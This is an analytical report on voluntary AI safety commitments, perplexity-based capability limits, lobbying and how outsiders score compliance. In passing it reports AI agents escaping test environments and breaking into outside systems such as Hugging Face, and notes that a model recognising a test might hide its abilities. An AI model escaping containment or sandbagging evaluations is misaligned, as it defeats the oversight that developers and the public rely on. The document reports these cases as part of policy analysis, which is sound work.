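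OpenAI argues for common rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. It said it had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. This problem is real, and Anthropic's 14 days also illustrate it. It explains why both companies prefer an agreement to a promise that only they would keep.

### How perplexity works

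OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores and called for industry-wide limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Before each word, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the text is "The ship left port", and model A gave the four words that actually appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, they give the whole sentence a probability of 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, because there are four words. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

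perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a better model, B, gave each of the four words a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability is a minimum perplexity. If the minimum were 3, a developer could train model A but not model B. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. In base two, the loss is 2 for model A and 1 for model B.

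Different companies' perplexity scores may not be directly comparable, because real models predict tokens, which are often fragments of words, and developers can split the same text differently. If another developer's software split the same sentence into eight tokens and its model also gave the whole sentence a probability of 1/256, the perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, or 2. The two models would predict the sentence equally well, but one score would be half the other. Developers could avoid this by measuring the loss per character on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a competent third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for this.

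### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The main one is that developers measure loss after pretraining. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good results in tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code, and the measure ignores whatever the model gains there. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give figures for four OpenAI models:

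| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki's post had already listed this weakness as one of four problems, along with comparing companies, linking the scores to practical tests, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. He also wanted limits to rest on perplexity "and other measurements", so the figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone but a weaker one against his full proposal.

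Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model assigns the correct token zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite.

Subtler tricks would be harder to spot. If a model has a perplexity of 2 on a 100-word text, its developer could raise that score to about 2.4 by training the model to give just one of the words a probability of one in a billion. The model would be practically as capable as before, but it would now comply with a rule that perplexity must stay above 2.3. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training data and algorithms, or retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden ability returns. They would need deep access to the company to do this, so even a limit based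 on a simple number would require intrusive checks.

The third drawback is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan's objection therefore draws partly on his own company's mistakes, which makes it more credible than a general warning about a rival's idea.

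He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but they are harder to standardise, and a model that recognises a test might hide some of its abilities.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers can keep discovering better training methods while a limit holds back new models. Someone could steal these unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rises. Waiting periods have a similar drawback, because unused capability builds up in the meantime. They still support a perplexity limit as a start, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance and the rules improve over time. That seems right, as long as governments understand that limiting pretraining is not the same as limiting capability.

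### The charge of regulatory capture

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI. The term means that an industry gets a law or regulator to serve its interests at the public's expense. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) took the appeals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a sign that the companies don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might simply want to block new competitors.

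Motives are hard to prove, but the likely costs are easier to compare:

| Proposal | Cost to its authors | Cost to smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None at first; a slowdown could later reduce the value of their shares | None until governments agree on rules |
| Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Small compared with Anthropic's revenue | Heavy for a young company, if the law covers it |
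| Wait of 60 to 90 days | High for a company with one of the best models | Lower while their own models are weaker |
| Government power to block training or releases | High and unpredictable | Also high, especially for open-weight developers |
| Export controls on China | Low for Anthropic | Heavy for Chinese developers |
| Limits based on perplexity | High for whoever reaches the limit first | Low until they catch up |

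Sacks has a point about audits and assessments. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it, while a company with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. To reduce this burden, a law can exempt small developers or give them free public evaluators. Free evaluation is the better remedy because a small company can also build a dangerous model, which an exemption would leave unchecked.

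The charge is also plausible for export controls. They would mainly burden Chinese developers, and Anthropic had already stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in 2025. Amodei may sincerely see the controls as a safety measure, but they help his company whether or not they improve safety.

Self-interest does not easily explain the proposed waiting period, because a company with one of the world's best models loses more than its rivals when it cannot use that model for research. A common capability limit would also hold back the leader while others caught up. The best argument that a limit would still benefit large companies is that they already have customers. A start-up whose only chance is to build something much better than Claude or ChatGPT could never do so under a strict limit, while the established companies kept their subscribers.

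The power to block a release would expose Anthropic to a government that has already restricted exports of one of the company's models. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to choose this method. Disclosing its scores also had a downside for OpenAI. Pachocki acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for making a real sacrifice.

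The companies have given up little so far. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the new measures to ruin the company.

Politicians have not been very receptive to these appeals, so if the companies are attempting regulatory capture, they have had little success so far. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and the White House increasingly saw the industry's leaders as a political liability. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic.

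### Does the lobbying match the public proposals?

Official records show little about what companies ask for in international rules. In the United States, companies have to report how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they lobby on, but not which changes they asked for. The EU's register has similar gaps, and the UN has no comparable register. Most of the useful evidence comes from leaked documents, published letters and political donations.

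In 2023, while Altman was calling for global regulation, *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. This lobbying is compatible with Altman's call if the global rules were meant for far more powerful models. But it meant that OpenAI was asking for strict rules in the future while seeking to loosen the only major AI law then under negotiation.

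In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on severe risks from frontier models, and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter bill that is now law in California.

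Companies can use international commitments as an argument when lobbying. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with CAISI. Using one set of documents for several authorities makes sense, but a Californian regulator that accepted a signature in place of its own checks would be relying on officials in Brussels whose reports it might never see.

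Mistral AI signed the EU code in July 2025, the same month it joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. In 2026 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, although he had reportedly advised President Trump against a federally supervised standards body. Both companies accepted the instrument with weaker enforcement and resisted the one with stronger enforcement. This fits Chesterman's observation that technology companies accept regulation mainly in theory, though Anthropic's support for SB 53 is an exception.

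Political donations are similarly divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund favours one national framework over separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

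Brockman donated as an individual, and his donation does not strictly contradict the limits he and Altman proposed in November, since a national law could include them. But Congress has not passed such a law. If the fund stops state laws first, developers will have fewer binding rules in the meantime, even if OpenAI's leaders say they would accept strict limits.

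## Why companies join some arrangements and stay out of others

Companies do much of their lobbying in private, but anyone can look up what they have signed. On the latest published lists, ten developers' choices look like this:

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
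| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sakana AI | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A "no" can mean that a company had no chance to join, rather than that it refused. All six companies in the White House accord are American, and there is no sign that Mistral, Cohere, Zhipu or Sakana AI had a chance to sign it. Sakana AI, the Japanese developer in the table, was less than a year old at the time of the Seoul summit.

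Only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all five arrangements. Both have also filed Hiroshima AI Process reports with the OECD, as have Google and Microsoft, but Meta and xAI have not.

Weak enforcement doesn't fully explain which arrangements companies join. The three that Meta joined give regulators no power over it, but Google signed the EU code, which the European Commission can use to check its conduct, and stayed out of the Paris Call, which nobody enforces. Microsoft also accepted the code but not the much looser White House accord. Location doesn't explain the choices in the table either, because three American companies signed in Paris when their government did not.

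### What the companies said

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, he objected to legal uncertainty and to requirements stricter than those of the AI Act, and thought the code could slow AI progress in Europe.

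The complaint about stricter requirements has some basis, since the code usually adds outside evaluators to the testing the Act requires. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because the code aims to give signatories legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Meta claims EU code could stifle AI Innovation* (2025).

Google had similar complaints and signed anyway. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that July that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe, and he also raised concerns about copyright and trade secrets. So Meta's stated objections probably don't fully explain its refusal. One difference is that Google and Microsoft sell AI to European businesses through their cloud services, and those customers want evidence that a supplier complies with the law. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so a signature would have been worth less to it, though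 Meta did not give this as a reason.

xAI explained its partial signature in a post on X at the end of July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. This choice is more informative than a full signature or a flat refusal. The safety chapter is the longest and most demanding of the three, so xAI was evidently less worried about the amount of work than about promises to rights holders.

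Neither Google nor Meta appears to have said publicly why it did not sign the Paris Call. The burden of the promises probably did not deter Google, which had already accepted stricter safety duties under the EU code. Google may not have wanted to sign a text that the US government had not signed, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did so. Meta may have stayed out because of its objections to European rules, but that is only a guess.

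Microsoft and Amazon have not publicly explained why they stayed out of the White House accord either. Both knew about it, since Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The two companies do not object to voluntary White House pledges in general. In March 2026 both promised to cover the electricity costs of their own data centres, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*.

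How the accord came about might have put them off. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan adds that Zuckerberg was talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and later sent a draft to other executives. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. A large company could reasonably hesitate to promise a new board committee on about a week's notice, in a text written by a competitor's chief executive. Haste could explain why companies stayed out in September, but not why they were still out in December, when the White House published deadlines and Stan listed the same six companies.

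Microsoft and Amazon are better known for selling other developers' models than for their own. That is another possible explanation, but not a very convincing one, because Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker and it signed.

### Six motives and how to tell them apart

Several motives can lead to the same signature, so a name on a list is poor evidence of why the company joined. What the company does before and afterwards is more useful:

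| Motive | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | The company joins where it sells or plans to sell | It joins in places where it has no business |
| Early warning of rules | It sends staff to drafting meetings, whether or not it later signs | It skips the drafting and signs the result |
| Reputation | It signs at public events and neglects work that nobody sees | It does costly safety work without publicising it |
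| Heading off stricter law | It offers a voluntary text and opposes a bill with the same content | It supports the bill |
| Pressure from a home government | It changes its position when the government does | It signs what the government has declined |
| Real concern about risk | It accepts costs that nobody required, even if rivals do not follow | It drops a safeguard once a competitor does |

Market access is the easiest motive to document because companies admit to it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI saw the EU code as a workable way to meet European rules and expand in the region. However, companies can enter the EU market without signing the code, so the value of signing depends on how much a company sells there.

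The accord could also prepare its signatories for future law, because the six companies would already have the required teams and committees if Congress ever turned the accord's steps into legislation. They had some reason to prepare. Three days after the lunch, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress under Democratic control.

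The same facts could also mean that companies hoped a voluntary text would make a law seem unnecessary. Zuckerberg's record is the best public evidence for this. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he and David Sacks played a key role in lobbying the president not to sign the order in May 2026. Zuckerberg later reportedly advised Trump against a federally supervised standards body, and in September he drafted an accord with no penalties, though he called it only a start. A bill containing only the accord's four layers of control would be a good test. Meta could hardly object to the cost of steps it had already promised to take, so opposition would suggest that it mainly wanted to avoid enforcement.

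Reputation probably mattered at the White House too. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and notes that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. They could therefore gain goodwill with little extra effort. Some also had damaged reputations to repair. Mascellino points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment.

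Home governments can put heavy pressure on developers, but that pressure doesn't always determine which arrangements a company joins. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest model, as SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reported. Five months later, Anthropic signed the Paris Call although the United States did not, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of an accord that the president had signed. The US government may not have cared what companies signed in Paris, in which case the Call is a weak test of their independence.

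Real concern about risk is the hardest motive for outsiders to establish. The day before the White House lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The delay is some evidence of sincerity because it costs money. But OpenAI's agent had already broken into Hugging Face, and another incident would have been very damaging. A company that cared only about its reputation might therefore have done the same. Safety measures that a company pays for and never advertises would be stronger evidence, but outsiders usually learn about them only from internal documents, former employees or court cases.

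The motives can also coexist in one company. A safety researcher at OpenAI may want outside testing because she fears what the next model could do, while the sales team wants it because a bank in Frankfurt asked for it. The difference matters if the bank loses interest, because only the researcher would still have her reason to want the testing.

### A two-company example

Even a company sincerely worried about risk has to consider what its competitors will do. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, can each adopt a filter that stops criminals from using their models to write malware. The filter costs its adopter 2 and benefits each company by 1.5, because both suffer when AI-assisted attacks make customers and politicians distrust the industry.

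If both adopt the filter, each pays 2 and receives 1.5 from each adoption, for a net gain of 1. If only Birch adopts it, Alder gains 1.5 without paying and Birch loses 0.5. If neither adopts it, both get 0.

Now suppose that an organisation offers a benefit of 1 to members only. These are Alder's results in each case:

| Alder's choice | If Birch adopts the filter | If Birch stays out |
|---|---|---|
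| Stay out | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adopt, with no members' benefit | 1 | −0.5 |
| Join and adopt, with a members' benefit of 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Join but do not adopt | 2.5 | 1 |

Without the members' benefit, Alder does better by staying out whatever Birch does. Birch faces the same choice, so both stay out and get 0, although each would get 1 if both adopted the filter. With the members' benefit, Alder does better by joining and adopting the filter. It gets 2 instead of 1.5 if Birch does the same, and 0.5 instead of 0 if Birch stays out.

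A company gains by joining if the members' benefit is larger than the cost of the measure minus what the company itself gains from it. Alder's filter costs 2 and gives Alder 1.5 in return, so the members' benefit only has to exceed 0.5 rather than the full 2.

Some arrangements offer benefits of this kind, such as the Frontier Model Forum's shared threat reports and the lighter regulatory scrutiny that signatories of the EU code can expect. The European Commission still questioned two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about their models' escapes from tests.

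Such a benefit is harder to find in the White House accord. Signatories get a place in the meetings where the companies will develop standards, but companies that don't sign also get much of the political benefit. If six companies' audits persuade Congress that the industry is behaving responsibly, Microsoft and Amazon benefit without hiring an auditor under the accord. Nobody has shown that this is why they stayed out, but it is what one would expect from the example.

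### Where the example fails

The most serious problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that a company can join and then not do what it promised. If Birch adopts the filter, Alder gets 2.5 if it signs without adopting it and 2 if it signs and adopts it. If Birch stays out, the figures are 1 and 0.5. A members' benefit alone can therefore get companies to sign without getting them to adopt the filter.

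Checks can make honesty the better choice. Cheating gains Alder 0.5 in either case, but if the organisation withdraws the benefit of 1 from any member it catches, Alder does better by being honest once the chance of getting caught is above one half. The checks don't have to be perfect, but an organisation that never checks can't rely on this effect. The OECD, for example, doesn't check the accuracy of the reports companies submit to it.

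The example also assumes that the filter costs both companies the same. A developer that already has one pays almost nothing to join, and its joining changes nothing. A filter may be nearly useless for a developer that publishes its weights, since users can remove it, and an effective alternative might cost 4. That developer would then need a members' benefit above 2.5 to join.

Competition can also undo the result. Suppose the filter makes a model slower, and a company without the filter takes customers worth 1 from a competitor that has it. If Birch joins, Alder would then get 2.5 by staying out and only 2 by joining. OpenAI described this situation when it said that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

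The calculation leaves out everyone outside the two companies. A hospital that avoids a cyberattack gains a great deal from the filter, but neither developer counts that gain. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that the public bears the costs of developers' unsafe decisions, and he called for legal liability and regulation. In the example, liability would make Alder pay for some of the harm caused by its lack of a filter. If Alder had to pay more than 0.5 in damages for staying out, it would be better off adopting the filter even without a members' benefit.

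Finally, withholding a benefit from outsiders can be dangerous. If the Forum keeps a report about a new jailbreak from a company that has not joined, that company's model stays vulnerable, and attackers can use the jailbreak to harm people who gain nothing from the Forum's incentive to join. Organisers would do better to share urgent warnings with everyone who can fix the problem and reserve for members benefits that don't affect safety, such as simpler paperwork.

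## Whether companies keep their commitments

Researchers, campaign groups and journalists have tried to check from outside whether companies keep their pledges. They need to find out whether a company has published evidence that it kept a pledge, whether it did keep it, and whether it would have done the same without pledging. Most published scores measure only the first of these.

### How outsiders score a promise

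Researchers break a promise into yes-or-no questions. They search the company's public documents for each answer, give each question one point or none, and average the points. The method is fairly transparent because anyone can look up the document behind a point, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers word the questions.

One promise from 2023 shows how much. Companies told the White House that they would either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or include those systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies, treats the two halves as separate items. Four companies earned the point for a new bounty and seven for including AI in an existing programme. The same findings can produce three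 different scores:

| Wording of the item | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The company did both | 3 of 16 companies | 19% |
| Two separate items, averaged (the study's method) | 11 of 32 points | 34% |
| The company did at least one | 8 of 16 companies | 50% |

The last wording is closest to the promise, which offered companies a choice. Amazon had included its AI systems in an existing programme but had no separate bounty for them. It scored 50%, although it had kept the promise in full on a literal reading.

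Scorers also have to decide what counts as evidence. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but got no point, because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. That strictness is reasonable for a public promise, though Salesforce may well have paid people for reporting flaws in those systems.

### The White House commitments

The study's four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, examined eight commitments. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more companies in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 items and scored each of the 16 companies on every item. They used only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, so the scores don't reflect later disclosures.

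Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. About half the decisions earned a point, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scores therefore depend a fair amount on the researchers' judgement.

Companies scored an average of 53% for keeping their commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had had the least time to meet its commitments.

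The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. These two ways of grouping the companies are nearly the same, because six of the first seven signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored only 37%, so signing early does not seem to matter much by itself. Companies also earned points directly for Forum membership on two of the 30 items, both about sharing information, but this can explain at most seven percentage points of the gap between members and other companies.

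| Subject | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection AI showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed a lasting arrangement with the government |
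| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The study gives both figures |

The top figure is misleading because half of the companies did not make audio or images and so passed by default. Without the four items on this subject, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

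The two figures for model weights differ because Palantir is scored zero in one and full marks in the other, presumably because it mostly builds on other companies' models and has few weights of its own to protect. Companies score lowest on weight security either way. It is also the subject where we can infer least from missing evidence, since publishing details of a company's defences could help a thief. The researchers accept this, but they point out that each of the three measures they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company. The others could probably have said more without much risk.

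A low score does not always mean that a company broke its commitments. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best available at the time, such as GPT-4. The researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was that powerful, so some companies could argue that the commitments did not yet apply to them.

The study makes three recommendations to governments that ask companies for commitments:

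- **Be precise.** State the goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. "Protecting children", one of the 2023 promises, does neither. Meta earned the point for working with child protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.
- **Match promises to companies.** A firm that doesn't develop models should not have to promise to protect their weights.
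- **Let the public verify.** Companies could publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, and whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

The researchers praised a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside the steps it has taken. They were less impressed that Meta counted its public model documents as keeping its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with the same items, so we can't tell how much the 16 companies have improved since 2024.

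### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The evaluator METR keeps a list of what the signatories have published. Combined with the publication dates, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives this picture of the 20 companies:

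| What happened | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published in summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Published in the last eight days before the deadline or on the day | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Had only a draft at the deadline and finished it later | xAI |
| Published, but timing unclear | Nvidia |
| Published something related that is not a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
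| Not known to have published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At least ten of the 20 signatories (50%) had finished a framework on time. Counting xAI and Nvidia raises the share to 60%, and also counting the related documents from IBM and Samsung raises it to 70%. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses the stricter standard and counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise.

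An earlier copy of METR's list includes only a draft from xAI. The company had promised a revised version within three months but took about six, and it released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in the meantime.

The six companies with no known framework are in different situations. Inflection AI had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit, so it was hardly a frontier developer by then. Mistral and Zhipu have a weaker excuse, since both kept releasing new models. In July 2026 outside reviewers were still urging them to publish full frameworks. Mistral has signed the EU code, which requires it to send a framework to the AI Office, so it may have an unpublished one.

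The pledge can't have caused Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to write their first frameworks, because those already existed. The five companies that published just before the deadline probably chose that week because of the pledge, since it is much less likely that they all chose it independently. It is harder to tell whether they would eventually have published without the pledge, because the EU was already drafting its code.

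The Midas Project, a watchdog group, rated the frameworks that companies had published and concluded that the companies had fallen short. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* notes that the group also found strengths, including the attention that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept them. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline with a framework whose commitments cannot be checked.

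### Weaker promises in newer frameworks

Companies have strengthened their frameworks in some ways and weakened them in others. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta's explains in more detail how the company identifies risks. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

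Some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause protects a careful company from less careful rivals, but if several developers have one, a single release without safeguards can let all of them relax their commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same pressure more generally, saying that when one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

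Revisions also make compliance harder to score. Suppose a company promises in 2024 to pause at a certain limit, deletes the promise in 2026 and then releases a model that exceeds the limit. The release complies with the company's current framework but breaks its original one. Scoring companies only against their latest framework would therefore reward them for promising less. The Seoul text allows changes if the company explains them publicly, so a fair scorer would keep the old version, check for the explanation and report the weakening separately.

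Companies can also act better than they promise. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came after it had weakened its written pledge. The pause is better evidence of caution than a sentence in a framework, although an incident prompted it.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI, publishes the best-known regular rating of AI companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff gathered public documents, test results and answers to a company survey up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

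| Company | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66 out of 4) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Fourth place, up from sixth |
| Z.ai (Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud | Fifth and sixth places |
| xAI | F, down from fourth place to seventh |
| DeepSeek, Mistral AI | F |

The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. Six of the nine got an F in this area, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. On governance, the reviewers advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisory group. They found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and they found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

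The index differs from the White House study because its experts judged how good a company's safety practices are, regardless of what it had promised. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so its F doesn't show that it broke them. The reviewers also attributed Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative, so even good conduct by Z.ai would be poor evidence that voluntary pledges work.

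Companies have objected to these ratings. Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* that the institute's summer 2025 edition did not cover all of its safety work. That is a fair complaint about any rating based mostly on public documents, though a company can partly fix the problem by publishing more or answering the survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of its winter edition, reported that five companies had answered the survey for the first time.

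The method has other weaknesses. Each expert decides how to weight each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven experts disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. The evidence also predates the testing incidents of July 2026. I would trust the index to separate the top three companies from the bottom three, but not to rank OpenAI against Google DeepMind.

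### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

None of these scores can show whether a pledge changed what companies did. Researchers have come much closer to answering that question for Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. By then, the industry's reputation had collapsed, especially after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

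Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and sent in a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. At first the programme required no outside verification, and the association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes.

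In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms. They could do this because American law requires larger plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners are members. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and type.

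Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that polluted more than similar companies. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox looked at changes within the same firm, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during those years. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

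The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have accurately reported a large reduction even if the programme caused none of it.

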